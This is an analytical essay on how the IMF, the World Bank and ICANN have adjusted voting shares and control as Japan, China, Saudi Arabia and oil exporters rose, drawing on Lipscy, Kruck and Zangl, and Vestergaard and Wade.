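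In 2005 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, wrote that developing countries felt left out and that many people thought the United States should share its authority over the internet's core resources. That year, in negotiations before a UN summit in Tunis, European governments proposed to internationalise control and limit ICANN's power to make policy. The proposal failed, and *Jefferson Rebuffed*, by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Malte Ziewitz, calls the outcome a missed opportunity. The summit did agree to create the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and campaigners can discuss such matters but cannot decide them.

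*The Rising Geopolitics* (2016), a Columbia University paper, describes how China and other governments kept pressing for control by states. None of them left. A large country could make its own networks use a national list, and Russia passed a law for a national system in 2019. But a national list is useful for reaching the rest of the world only if it copies ICANN's, so it is more a protection against being cut off than a rival.

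Lipscy's theory explains the case well up to this point, but it explains the ending less well. In 2014 the US government announced that it would give up its contract, and it did so in October 2016. If poor outside options were all that mattered, it could have kept the contract. Less than a year before the announcement, Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, had revealed large-scale American surveillance of the internet, which made US oversight much harder to defend. The United States seems to have given up the contract because of criticism, since the threat of exit was too weak to persuade it.

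The governments that wanted control did not get it. The United States said it would not accept a replacement led by governments, and its role passed to ICANN's own community of companies, engineers, user groups and officials. The Internet Governance Project's *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025) reports that Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks this arrangement has worked. In Mueller's view, it has protected the internet's registries from struggles between states and looks better than the attempts to impose state control. China gained little formal voice from the change, though its economy had grown several times over since ICANN's founding.

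### Testing the theory on the IMF and the World Bank

A single case can't separate the effect of an institution's field from the effects of its other features, so Lipscy's main statistical test in *Explaining Institutional Change* compares the IMF and the World Bank, which are alike in most other ways. Both came out of the same 1944 conference, have the same members and very similar internal rules, and weight votes by members' financial shares. If the rules or the mix of members decided how fast votes shifted, votes should have shifted at a similar pace in both.

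The IMF lends to countries in crisis, while the World Bank provides development aid. The theory predicts that changes in members' economic weight will show up sooner at the World Bank, where dissatisfied members can take their money elsewhere. Lipscy found that bargaining outcomes at the two institutions diverged sharply, as the theory predicts. The book adds that Japan threatened in the 1980s to withhold money from both institutions unless it got more votes, staff and respect for its ideas about development. It achieved these aims much faster at the World Bank.

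This is a good design because it holds constant many factors that usually confound comparisons between institutions. But it compares only one pair, and the two institutions differ in more than how easily states could replace them.

Ayse Kaya's *Power and Global Economic Institutions* (2015) reports that in the reforms of 2008–2010, Brazil, China and India turned their economic growth into votes more successfully at the IMF than at the World Bank. Kaya explains such differences partly by how members fund an institution. The World Bank's main lending arm raises money by selling bonds, while the IMF relies more on its members, so a rising state's money should count for more at the IMF. Kaya also points to what the dominant states think an institution is for. For example, a government that thinks the World Bank should serve only the poorest countries may see less reason to give large middle-income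 borrowers more say in it.

Later events at the World Bank also fit the theory poorly. A working paper by Jakob Vestergaard and Robert Wade, which draws on interviews with Bank staff and directors, describes long and contentious attempts to reallocate shares since 2008. China, India and Indonesia still have far fewer shares than their economic size would justify.

Lipscy could answer that China did use its outside option by founding the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. That is a fair reply, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory then fits both an institution in a competitive field that adjusts and one that refuses and whose members build alternatives. The evidence against it would be an institution in such a field that neither adjusts nor loses business. The World Bank since 2008 may be close to that, depending on how much business it has lost to newer lenders.

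### Threats, payments, shame and persuasion

Lipscy's account of bargaining centers on threats, but rising states have other methods. Andreas Kruck and Bernhard Zangl, in *The Adjustment of International Institutions to Global Power Shifts* (2020), sort the methods by two choices. A state can bargain, using threats and promises, or it can argue. Either way, it can seek a larger share of the existing benefits or offer to increase the benefits for everyone. Together, these choices give four strategies.

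| | Taking a larger share | Increasing the benefits for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Power bargaining (China at the IMF, 2012) | Strategic cooptation (India's nuclear deal, 2008) |
| Arguing | Rhetorical coercion (Brazil on drug patents, 2001) | Principled persuasion (the United States in NATO) |

In power bargaining, a challenger forces defenders of the existing rules to give way by threatening to break rules, block decisions, withdraw support, leave the institution or set up a competing body. In 2012 China threatened to stop helping the IMF contain the financial crisis, which led to an agreement with the United States to make IMF surveillance, the monitoring of members' economic policies, more even-handed.

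In strategic cooptation, a rising power wins the consent of states that defend the existing rules by offering them something in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. India first tested one in 1974 and never signed the treaty. In 2008 it offered to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the group of states that controls nuclear exports then allowed sales to India's civilian reactors. Kruck and Zangl describe this as recognition in practice. India did not get the formal status, and the treaty's text did not change.

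In rhetorical coercion, a challenger shames defenders of the existing rules by showing that they do not live up to their own principles. Brazil did this in 2001 when the United States resisted changing World Trade Organization (WTO) patent rules that kept essential medicines expensive. The method can work without convincing the target if refusing in public becomes too embarrassing, so it depends on an audience that cares about the inconsistency.

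Principled persuasion means trying to change the defenders' minds. Kruck and Zangl's example is the American argument that NATO members should each spend 2 percent of output on defense for the good of the whole alliance. But American leaders have also hinted that they might not defend allies who spend too little, which is power bargaining. Kruck and Zangl accept that states often mix the methods.

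None of these four cases shifted votes or created a seat. China won a change in monitoring, India an exception to export rules, Brazil a more generous reading of patent law, and the United States larger military budgets. They show how states change rules, but are only indirect evidence of how states gain voice. Japan's revision of its "unequal treaties" in the late nineteenth century bears more directly on status. Western powers had imposed these treaties, which, among other things, exempted their citizens from Japanese courts. Japan accused them of hypocrisy and also argued patiently that it was an ordinary sovereign state. The accusations showed that Japan was serious, and the arguments reassured Western powers that it would not keep raising its demands. That reassurance addresses R's problem in the bargaining example, where R could not promise to stop at 10 percent.

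Kruck and Zangl expect states that want small reforms to offer and persuade, and states that want to change an institution's basic principles to threaten and shame. Arguing also requires soft power, meaning audiences must see the state as having some authority. *How Do States Renegotiate International Institutions* (Lipscy 2020) tests this on Japan since the Second World War, against the alternative that states combine whatever methods look useful. By Kruck and Zangl's account, Lipscy finds that relative power matters more to the choice of method than how closely the two sides' aims agree.

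No strategy succeeds reliably. Japan's threats did not end the ban on commercial whaling, but China gained observer status in the Arctic Council by offering practical support and pointing out that it was the Arctic's nearest neighbor among non-members. A challenger seems most likely to succeed when it agrees with the defenders only moderately. If it disagrees with them about everything, the two sides have nothing to trade, and if it agrees too closely, the defenders expect it to keep cooperating anyway and offer it nothing. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan faced the second problem when they sought permanent seats on the Security Council, since the other members could assume that they would keep supporting UN missions.

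### Declining powers also make demands

According to Kruck and Zangl, states that are losing ground also find that old rules no longer suit them, so looking only at rising states' demands for change and established states' resistance misses about half of the subject. The United States and the European Union, for example, wanted India and other growing economies to accept limits on carbon emissions that the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, had not imposed on them. The rising states defended the existing rules, and the established powers offered them climate finance in exchange for accepting limits, a form of strategic cooptation in which the established powers were the ones seeking change.

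Equal voting produces similar complaints. The United States paid the largest share of the budget of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organisation, but regularly lost votes there. In 1984 it demanded a rule requiring decisions to have major contributors' support. The members refused and the United States left, predicting that its departure would speed up reform. Serious reform came only in 1999, and the country stayed away for almost twenty years. But at the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN lender to poor farmers, the United States won favourable voting rules by threatening to withdraw its money.

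An established power has an advantage in such disputes because it usually pays more and can hurt the institution more by leaving. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that powerful countries have long used withdrawal, or the threat of it, to pressure other members, according to Good Authority's *Trump plans to pull the U.S. out of dozens of organizations*. But a country that leaves also loses influence that took decades to build. *Five Questions on America's Withdrawal from International Organizations*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, argues that the United States is abandoning such advantages while authoritarian governments increasingly try to lead the same institutions.

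### Where the theories disagree, and what a fast shift would change

The theories make conflicting predictions about a dominant state that pulls further ahead, as the United States might with advanced AI. Organski expected danger when a challenger draws level, so a widening lead should make war less likely. In Lipscy's theory, a widening lead can unsettle institutions because the leader has better alternatives to them and can demand more. John Ikenberry, another political scientist, expects a wise leader to limit its use of power and leave other states some influence so that they stay. Kaya points out that this view and the older theories of power both imply that the leader will eventually give rising states more votes, but neither explains why that takes so long.

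Scholars also differ over what makes a state dissatisfied. Organski and Gilpin start from a gap between a state's power and its privileges. Lipscy likewise reports a shared sense of unfairness among officials in Japan, China and India. But Jonas Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen, whom Kruck and Zangl cite, surveyed elites in six countries about eight institutions and found that their own country's representation had little effect on how legitimate they thought an institution was. Principles such as democracy mattered more. Governments may care more about their votes than elites in general do, or they may present a wish for influence as a complaint about fairness.

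All of these theories are based mainly on slow power shifts between states. Japan and China each took decades to rise, which gave members many chances to test threats, lose patience and try again. Kruck and Zangl define a power shift as a change within less than a decade, but this covers the period in which a state comes close to or overtakes others in some field, usually at the end of a long rise.

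The example of R shows how much the speed of a power shift could matter. R has no leverage until its outside option passes 72, and the incumbents stop conceding once the option passes 102, the value of membership with 21 percent of the votes. A deal is possible only between these points. If the option starts at 50 and improves by 3 units a year, a deal is possible from about 7 to 17 years after the start. If it improves by 15 units a year, a deal is possible only from about 1.5 to 3.5 years after the start. Members who review votes every five years would have two chances to make a deal in the slow case, in years 10 and 15, but none in the fast one.

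Members can act between reviews if they are frightened enough. During the 2008 financial crisis, the rich G7 countries quickly turned the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, into a forum for heads of government, partly because they needed the emerging economies' money to stabilise world finance. But the G20 is an informal club with no votes to reallocate, so changing it was much easier than amending a treaty.

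Advanced AI could also change how hard institutions are to replace. If AI systems could do the work of the IMF's economists, a rival would need fewer experts and would be easier to set up. It would still need money, confidential data and a broad membership, which AI does not directly supply. Even very capable AI would hardly change ICANN's position, which depends on everyone using the same list.

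The theories apply least well to companies. Lipscy counts private suppliers as a source of competition, so a company could weaken an institution by offering governments a substitute for what the institution does. But the bargaining example does not include a party that starts outside the institution.

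## How did the IMF and the World Bank respond to the rise of Japan and China?

Japan and then China rose from modest positions in the IMF and the World Bank to become their second- and third-largest shareholders. Both institutions publish their members' votes, so anyone can check when the votes shifted and which members gave them up. In 2008 the IMF's members also adopted a formula for what each quota should be, but they have never fully applied it.

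### The IMF's quota formula

The formula combines four measures of a member's place in the world economy. Each is a percentage of the total for all members.

| Measure | Weight | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 50% | Three-year average, with 60 percent of the weight on market exchange rates and 40 percent on purchasing-power parity (PPP) |
| Openness | 30% | Payments to and from other countries for goods, services, income and transfers, averaged over five years |
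| Variability | 15% | How far receipts from abroad and capital flows depart from their trend over 13 years |
| Reserves | 5% | Official holdings of foreign currency, gold and IMF reserve assets, averaged over a year |

Colodenco and colleagues give the full calculation:

Calculated quota share = (0.5 × output + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

A final step rescales the results to add up to 100. A member with 10 percent of world output at market rates and 20 percent at PPP has a blended output share of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20, or 14 percent. If it also has 8 percent of world openness, 4 percent of variability and 20 percent of reserves, the sum inside the brackets is 7 + 2.4 + 0.6 + 1, or 11.

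The exponent of 0.95, known as the compression factor, narrows the differences between members. A member whose sum is 100 times another's gets about 79 times the share, instead of 100 times.

Output measures how much a member can contribute, and variability is a rough guide to how likely it is to need a loan. Openness is the most disputed measure. One percentage point of world openness adds 0.3 to a member's sum, as much as one point of world output at market rates. But openness includes the full value of goods and payments each time they cross a border, so it favors small trading and financial centers. If members applied the formula strictly, Luxembourg's quota share would rise by 0.41 percentage points and Indonesia's by 0.37, although Indonesia has more than 400 times as many people.

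### Why the formula does not decide quotas

The formula's result is a starting point for negotiation. The IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, requires regular reviews of quotas but does not prescribe any measure for dividing them. According to Colodenco and colleagues, the founders chose the variables and weights of the first formula in 1944 to produce quotas that the major economies had already agreed on.

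IMF members normally leave existing quotas alone and redistribute only the increase. They can divide it in proportion to existing quotas, which changes nobody's share, by the quota formula, which moves every member part of the way toward its calculated share, or by giving particular members extra quota on negotiated terms. In past reviews, members distributed an average of about 70 percent of the increase in proportion to existing quotas.

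Even if a review allocated all new quota by the formula, it would close only part of the gap. If total quotas rise by half, two-thirds of the new total follows the old distribution and one-third follows the formula. The last column below applies this arithmetic to the shares that Colodenco and colleagues calculated.

| Member or group | Actual quota share (%) | Share if all quotas followed the formula (%) | Share if only a 50 percent increase followed it (%) |
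|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Euro area and Britain | 26.5 | 22.1 | 25.0 |
| Japan | 6.5 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| China | 6.4 | 14.6 | 9.1 |
| Other emerging Asia | 6.6 | 9.1 | 7.4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7.9 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

Any change in IMF quotas needs 85 percent of the votes, so the United States can block one alone with its 16.5 percent. If quotas strictly followed the IMF's formula, the United States would have 13.99 percent of the votes and China 13.84 percent. The United States would lose its veto, and China would still be more than a percentage point short of one. The euro area countries and Britain could still block a change by voting together.

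Nobody expects members to apply the formula strictly, because the US government would have to vote to give up its own veto. The last column shows that if a 50 percent increase followed the formula, the United States would have about 15.7 percent of the votes and keep its veto, while China would have about 8.7 percent and pass Japan. Members could therefore have given China substantially more votes without ending the American veto.

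### Japan's two climbs

Japan overtook West Germany in 1968 to become the second-largest market economy, but it still ranked fifth at the IMF in 1980. It rose to second place, tied with Germany, only when a review that members agreed to in 1990 took effect in 1992. Britain, which had ranked second since the IMF's founding, fell to fourth, tied with France.

Japan became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984, eight years before it reached that rank at the IMF. Lipscy explains the gap by Japan's better outside option in development aid. Another possible explanation is that the two institutions raised capital differently. *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025) lists six selective capital increases, which issue new shares to only some members, that the Bank's members agreed between 1966 and 1998, including one in 1984. IMF members relied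 mainly on increases that left each member's proportion of the total unchanged.

The two explanations are hard to separate because members choose which kind of increase to use. If Japan could credibly threaten to take its money elsewhere, the Bank's other members had a reason to arrange a selective increase, and the procedure would then be part of how they accommodated Japan.

Japan still has the second-largest share of votes in both institutions, though its economy has shrunk relative to others. Its share in the Bank's main lending arm was 7.84 percent just before 2008 and has since fallen by one percentage point. Its share at the IMF is only 0.06 percentage points larger than China's. Almost any redistribution of votes based on output would now move Japan out of second place, so Japan, which once pressed for change, is now among the states resisting it.

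### The 2010 reform and the US Congress

China rose much further than the early reforms allowed for. Its share of world output at market exchange rates grew from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double total quotas and to direct part of the increase to underrepresented members. These extra allocations were based only on output, not on the quota formula's other measures. China's quota share rose from 4.0 to 6.4 percent and its share of votes from about 3.8 to 6.1 percent, which moved it from sixth place to third. The United States lost about a quarter of a percentage point but kept its veto.

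The governors tied the new quotas to an amendment of the Articles under which member countries would elect the whole Executive Board. The five largest members had previously appointed their own directors. An amendment also needs 85 percent of the votes, and US law requires Congress to approve any amendment. The administration had negotiated the reform and supported it. Most of the extra US quota would come from money the United States had already promised to the IMF through a standing credit line, so the total US commitment would barely change. Some members of Congress still objected to the risk to taxpayers and to the IMF's very large loans to Greece.

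Congress approved the reform in December 2015, and it took effect on January 26, 2016, more than five years after the governors had agreed to it. In that time, China's share of world output at market rates rose from about 9 percent to about 15 percent. The gap between its share of output and its share of votes, which the reform was meant to reduce, grew from about 5 percentage points when the governors voted to about 9 when the reform took effect.

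The delay also shows that either the president or Congress can use the US veto. Even after a president agrees to a reform that protects American interests, Congress can hold it up for reasons that have little to do with the country gaining votes.

### The reviews that changed no shares

Members had planned to follow the 2010 reform with a better quota formula. In January 2013 the Executive Board reaffirmed that the formula should be simple, transparent, broadly acceptable and possible to calculate from good data, but members did not agree on a new one. The next review ended in February 2020 without any increase in quotas. Members instead agreed to lend the IMF more through its standing credit line, which does not give them votes.

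The IMF's 2023 review raised every quota by half, leaving members' shares unchanged. Colodenco and colleagues call this unprecedented in recent history. The IMF was promised more permanent money, but China did not get the gain calculated under the quota formula, which would have raised its share from 6.4 to 9.1 percent. That allocation would have left the US veto intact, so a wish to keep the veto cannot by itself explain the result. It would also have put China ahead of Japan and reduced the combined share of the euro area and Britain by about 1.5 percentage points. The United States would have moved closer to the 15 percent threshold for a veto, and a third increase of the same kind would take it below.

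When they ended the review, members asked the Executive Board to propose ways of redistributing quotas, including a new formula, by June 2025. In April 2025, the ministers and central bankers who guide the IMF asked the Board to begin with general principles. The IMF (2026) published the resulting *Diriyah Guiding Principles*, a list of eight principles rather than a formula, in April 2026, almost a year after the original deadline.

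Both sides can find support in the principles. Changes in quota shares should "better reflect members' relative positions in the world economy," reduce representation gaps, protect the poorest members, and be regular and timely. They should also be gradual and widely acceptable, while "avoiding excessive change" in any member's share, up or down, in a single review.

The principles give no number for "excessive," but the increase China received in 2010, about 2.4 percentage points of quota share, is a rough guide. If members granted at most that much in each review, China would need four reviews to reach its present calculated share. The next review is due by December 2028 and reviews take place about every five years, so China's quota share would match its calculated share around 2043 if the calculated share stayed the same. The same limit would apply to quota increases that followed a shift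 in output caused by advanced AI.

Developing countries welcomed the principles but read them as a commitment to act. The finance ministers of the Group of Twenty-Four, a coalition of developing countries, asked for "timely and meaningful progress" in the next review and said that reform should increase the voice of all emerging and developing economies (IMF, *Intergovernmental Group of Twenty-Four on International Monetary Affairs and Development*, 2026). Three days later, the IMF's steering committee endorsed the principles as a "significant collective achievement" in a statement issued by its chair (IMF, 2026). The chair issued the statement alone because the committee could not agree on a joint one. This was the eighth time that had happened, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), a British group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank.

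### After the meetings of October 2026

The IMF and the World Bank held their annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026. Lawder (2026), in *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks*, reports that members' main concerns included helping countries that were short of money because of wars and high energy prices. The 2023 increase in IMF quotas still needed approval from the US Congress, a month before the deadline for members to consent.

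US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a written statement that the administration was working to secure that approval. He also wrote that any future realignment should use a new formula and reflect members' relative position in the world economy, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026). China's central bank governor asked for a new formula at the same meetings, so the two largest economies agree that one is needed.

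The United States and China may even agree on part of a new quota formula. One that counted only output, with the present blend of market rates and PPP, would give the United States about 21 percent and China about 18 percent before compression, both more than under the current formula. Europe's trading economies would be among those to lose share, because they benefit from the current weight on openness, and together they can block a change. An 18 percent share would also be enough to give China a veto, which is a problem for Washington.

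Colodenco and colleagues looked for formulas that the present membership might accept. They assumed that the United States and the Europeans would have to keep their vetoes and that China could not gain one. One proposal gives output 85 percent of the weight and variability 15 percent, and increases the compression by lowering the exponent to 0.903. With that exponent, a member whose weighted sum was 100 times another's would have 64 times the other's share. The extra weight on output raises the shares of the United States and China, and the compression lowers them again. The other proposal keeps openness, at 15 percent, because members are unlikely to agree to drop it.

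Raising the basic votes that every member receives equally would help most developing countries, but it would reduce China's share unless China also received more quota. Satisfying both would therefore require both changes. Raising basic votes requires amending the Articles, and the amendment would have to go through the US Congress again.

Bessent's statement also contained a condition that could postpone all of this. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that he wants future reviews to depend on whether the IMF needs more resources, and that he thinks it has enough. Members normally redistribute shares by deciding who gets new quotas. If the United States accepts an increase only when the IMF is short of money, and thinks it is not, there will be no new quotas to allocate, however good the formula.

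### The World Bank's realignments

Members of the World Bank's main lending arm buy shares of capital instead of paying quotas. Between 2008 and 2010 they agreed on reforms that moved 4.59 percentage points of the votes from developed countries to a group of "developing and transition countries." The group's membership has not changed since 2008, and it still includes South Korea and Singapore, which are both rich.

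The table below shows how the votes of some large shareholders changed, calculated from figures that Vestergaard and Wade give.

| Member | Before 2008 (%) | Change from the 2008–2010 reforms (points) | Change from 2010 to 2018 (points) | After the 2018 reform (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.34 | −0.36 | −0.11 | 15.87 |
| Japan | 7.84 | −0.95 | −0.06 | 6.83 |
| China | 2.78 | +1.67 | +1.26 | 5.71 |
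| Germany | 4.48 | −0.44 | +0.03 | 4.07 |
| Britain | 4.29 | −0.54 | −0.02 | 3.73 |
| France | 4.29 | −0.54 | −0.02 | 3.73 |
| India | 2.78 | +0.15 | 0 | 2.93 |
| All developing and transition countries | 42.60 | +4.59 | +0.21 | 47.40 |

China's share more than doubled, and China received about three-fifths of the group's total gain. India, which had the same share as China before 2008, gained only 0.15 points. The 2010 reform did not follow a formula agreed in advance. Officials described it to Vestergaard and Wade as a set of "backroom deals" that left many participants dissatisfied.

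Members then promised a review every five years and, in 2016, agreed on a formula. It gives 80 percent of the weight to output, measured with the same blend of market rates and PPP as in the IMF's formula. The remaining 20 percent depends on contributions to the Bank's arm that makes grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries. Developing countries asked for recognition of the interest they had paid on their own loans, which had also helped to finance the Bank, but most shareholders refused.

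The choice of formula affects who can claim to be underrepresented. By the Bank's measure, the United States and Britain have too few votes, as do China and India, while Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela have too many. The Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* argues that coalitions for reform are hard to build because both groups include rich and poor countries.

The formula guided the 2018 reform, in which members increased the number of shares by more than a fifth. China gained 1.26 percentage points, and the next largest gain was Qatar's, at 0.037 points. Developing and transition countries as a group ended only 0.21 points above the level agreed in 2010, partly because some had not bought all the shares offered in the 2010 reform, often because their parliaments had not approved the purchase.

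Members changed nothing in the 2020 review. Constituencies with more than half of the votes wanted to close it without an adjustment, while those with just over 20 percent wanted further work on one. The pandemic had made negotiation difficult, and some members argued that it was too soon after 2018.

The review due in 2025 also stalled. The Bank did not publish the report on options it had scheduled for that spring. By April 2026 the Group of Twenty-Four was asking for progress on unallocated shares and for preparations for the 2030 review.

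### What blocks the next change at the Bank

The Bank's Articles protect existing shareholders more directly than the IMF's do. When the Bank issues new shares, every member has a pre-emptive right to buy enough of them to keep its percentage. Suppose the Bank has 100 shares and issues 20 more, which most members want to sell to a rising state that holds 5. A member with 10 shares can still buy 2 of the new ones and stay at 10 percent. If every member uses this right, the rising state can buy only 1 new share, and its 6 shares out of 120 are still 5 percent.

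Any realignment therefore depends on members choosing not to use a right they have, and it also needs three-quarters of the votes. The United States cannot block a share issue alone, but it could do so with Japan and Germany.

Interviewees gave Vestergaard and Wade several reasons why members have been unwilling to give China much more voting power. The US government is determined to allow China no more than a marginal increase. Japan would find it unacceptable for China to overtake it, and one interviewee said Japan "would rather sink to the bottom of the sea." The United States also prefers to keep Japan second, since Japan usually votes with it.

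France and Britain have a more concrete interest because the Bank's Articles let the five largest shareholders appoint their own directors, while most other members share directors. China's rise to third place in 2010 pushed France and Britain into a tie for fifth. The Board temporarily let both keep their own directors, and in 2015 it was asked to extend the arrangement. If votes followed output, India would also move up, and Germany would be the only European country left in the top five.

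The interviewees have a stake in the dispute, and Vestergaard and Wade favor reform, but the account fits the figures. Members that would lose a rank or a seat have resisted, even when few votes would shift.

### The end of lending to China

China part-owns the World Bank and also borrows from it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Bank and the Asian Development Bank together provided more than $17 billion to China's government and companies between 2020 and 2025, though the annual amount fell by more than half. China's income per person has been above the level at which the World Bank starts discussing an end to lending every year since 2016, and China holds about $3.5 trillion in foreign reserves.

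In 2018, when they last increased the Bank's shares, members also agreed to limit lending to countries above that level, but they left the final decision to the borrower. A 2021 US law directs American representatives to press for an end to the Bank's lending to China. Chinese officials have defended the loans as a way to learn from the Bank's standards and expertise. About 300 million people in China still live on less than $8.30 a day.

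In June 2026 China had given no sign that it was considering an end to its borrowing, but by October there was a plan to phase out lending to it. Bessent called the planned phase-outs for China and Poland "an important milestone" in a statement that gave no date for either.

Ending loans to China weakens one argument against giving it more votes. A director from a rich country made that argument by asking Vestergaard and Wade, "Since when do the customers control a bank?" If China no longer borrowed, it would be only an owner and contributor, like Japan, which borrowed from the Bank until the 1960s. But ending the loans without raising China's votes would give it fewer reasons to value its membership and make alternatives to the Bank more attractive.

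### Accommodation up to a limit

By the strict definition, both institutions have accommodated China. The IMF reform of 2010 and the Bank's reforms of 2010 and 2018 gave China additional votes that it can now use, and states still make the relevant decisions at both. The dispute is over how significant this accommodation is.

Critics argue that the reforms have been too small for the size of the shift. China's IMF quota is 44 percent of what the IMF's formula assigns to it, while Japan's is 149 percent. China's share of world output grew by 14 percentage points between 2000 and 2024, but its share of votes in the World Bank's main lending arm has grown by about 3 points since the reforms began. Vestergaard and Wade think the repeated promises of "equitable voting power" have themselves become a danger, because each review that fails to deliver it makes the institution look less trustworthy.

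Rich countries provided most of the capital and still supply most of the money for the poorest borrowers, so they are reluctant to hand control to others. That explains their caution about giving borrowers a majority, but not why Japan should have more votes than China. The incumbents have a better argument for gradual change, because correcting voting shares at the IMF all at once would more than double China's share at the expense of Europe, Latin America and Africa as well as the United States. Several people whom Vestergaard and Wade interviewed also thought the 2018 agreement was an achievement, given the pre-emptive rights.

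The US government also has a security argument for refusing China more votes. It regards China as a rival and expects it to use its votes against American policy. This reason is coherent, but it differs from those in the official principles, which refer to members' positions in the world economy. The security argument also implies that more economic growth will not bring China more votes.

The IMF and the World Bank have only partly adapted to China's rise. From 2008 to 2018, members moved votes toward China slowly and in steps. Neither institution has agreed a redistribution since 2018, though China is now more underrepresented at the IMF than it was before the 2010 reform. None of the changes took away the United States' veto, Japan's second place, or France's and Britain's own directors at the Bank. Japan's rise had led to a larger change, since Britain gave up second place at the IMF.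 Japan was an American ally, which may explain why it gained more than China better than the difference between the two institutions does. The easy-exit theory fits Japan's faster climb at the Bank, but China has nearly the same share of votes in both institutions.

Vestergaard and Wade propose a bargain to break the deadlock at the Bank. Members would agree that by 2030 no country's shareholding should differ from its calculated share by more than 20 percent, and large shareholders would have to contribute to the fund for the poorest countries. China would pay more and get more votes, while the United States would pay less and keep both its veto and its right to choose the Bank's president. Based on IMF figures, the same limit at the Fund would raise China's share of quotas from 6.4 to at least 11.7 percent and cut Japan's from 6.5 to at most 5.2 percent.

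## Has any institution reallocated voice quickly?

China waited more than five years for the IMF's 2010 reform to take effect, and members have not agreed on another redistribution since. They moved faster in the 1970s. Oil-exporting countries roughly quadrupled the price of oil in late 1973 and early 1974 and grew rich within months. In January 1975 a committee of finance ministers agreed to double the exporters' combined share of quotas, according to an IMF annual report.

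### The oil exporters at the IMF

The agreement was part of the sixth general review of quotas. Ministers raised total quotas by about a third, to 39 billion special drawing rights (SDR), the reserve asset that the IMF issues and uses as its unit of account. They also promised that the collective share of other developing countries would not fall, so the exporters' larger share would have to come from the industrial countries.

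| Group | Votes before the review (%) | Votes after the review (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial countries | 57.7 | 55.1 |
| Other developed and more advanced developing countries | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Major oil exporters | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| All remaining members | 27.3 | 25.8 |

The remaining members, mostly poorer countries, lost voting share despite the promise, which covered only quotas. Poorer countries relied more on basic votes, which were fixed at 250 per member and so shrank as a share of all votes as quotas grew. The industrial countries' share fell by 2.7 percentage points and the poorer members' by about 1.5.

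Amending the IMF's founding treaty then took 80 percent of the votes, so any member with more than 20 percent could block an amendment. The review would cut the US share from 20.75 to 19.96 percent, and the United States accepted this on the understanding that the threshold would rise to 85 percent, which kept its veto. The bargain that made room for the oil exporters therefore also strengthened the rule that now limits how much room members can make for China.

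Governors approved the new quotas in March 1976, but the quotas could not take effect until the treaty amendment did. According to a later IMF report, that happened on April 1, 1978, more than four years after the price of oil rose. A doubling in that time is fast by the IMF's standards, but the next oil shock began within a year and made the new shares out of date.

### Saudi Arabia's loan

Saudi Arabia joined the IMF in 1957 with a quota of $10 million, the seventh smallest of 62 members. By 1981 it had the sixth largest. *Fund Finances*, a chapter of the IMF's official history, attributes the rise to a series of loans.

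In 1974 and 1975 Saudi Arabia lent the IMF SDR 2.25 billion for a facility that helped countries pay for oil. It also contributed the most to an account that subsidised interest on the facility's loans. The IMF's sixth quota review raised Saudi Arabia's quota to SDR 600 million, or 1.5 percent of the total. The World Bank (1977) expected to give Saudi Arabia a 1.44 percent share of its capital.

Saudi Arabia gained a seat on the IMF's Executive Board as a creditor, before its larger quota took effect. The five largest members appointed their own directors, and an existing rule gave the same right to the two members whose money the IMF had used most over the previous two years.

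In 1980 and 1981, after the second rise in oil prices, Saudi Arabia ran a current account surplus of about $40 billion a year, by far the largest in the world. The IMF's managing director, Jacques de Larosière, thought the organisation would need to borrow SDR 6–7 billion a year to meet demand for its loans. In June 1980 he raised the idea with the governor of the Saudi central bank. Saudi officials called their quota "extremely unsatisfactory" and asked for one in the same proportion to their calculated quota as the average member's. That would double it from SDR 1.04 billion to 2.1 billion and put Saudi Arabia ahead of Canada and Italy.

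Some industrial countries tried to keep the Saudi quota below Italy's, and then to place it between Italy's and Canada's. Their attempt failed after de Larosière appealed to the US Treasury Secretary, Donald Regan. The Executive Board approved the full increase on March 27, 1981, nine months after the first conversation. Six weeks later Saudi Arabia agreed to lend SDR 8 billion, perhaps the largest loan in history until then.

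Saudi Arabia's position was strong because the IMF had few other lenders. Eighteen industrial countries together offered about SDR 1.3 billion, and the United States offered nothing. Kuwait and Abu Dhabi refused to lend because the IMF and the World Bank had not let the Palestine Liberation Organization observe their annual meetings. The IMF could have borrowed from private investors, but the big creditor countries feared losing the check on its lending that they had because every quota increase needed their consent. Saudi Arabia supplied about 86 percent of the money raised in that round.

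Saudi Arabia gave up little to get a permanent quota. Its loan to the IMF was temporary, earned a market-based rate of interest, and had to be repaid in parts, each within six years. Saudi Arabia also won a say over policy, because its officials pressed for a limit on the IMF's debts and the Board adopted one close to what they wanted.

Other members' losses were uneven. Between 1979 and the mid-1980s, the share of quotas held by the seven largest industrial economies fell from 50.3 to 48.9 percent, a relative decline of about 3 percent, while the share of the small low-income countries fell from 5.0 to 4.3 percent, a relative decline of 14 percent. Saudi Arabia was not the only cause, because China's quota more than tripled in 1980 after the People's Republic took over the country's seat.

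Good relations with Washington may have mattered as much as money. Saudi Arabia was an American partner, and its doubling went through after an appeal to an American official. But the 1975 agreement also covered exporters on bad terms with the United States, such as Libya and Iraq, so good relations cannot explain the whole shift. They explain the quick second step better than the slower first one.

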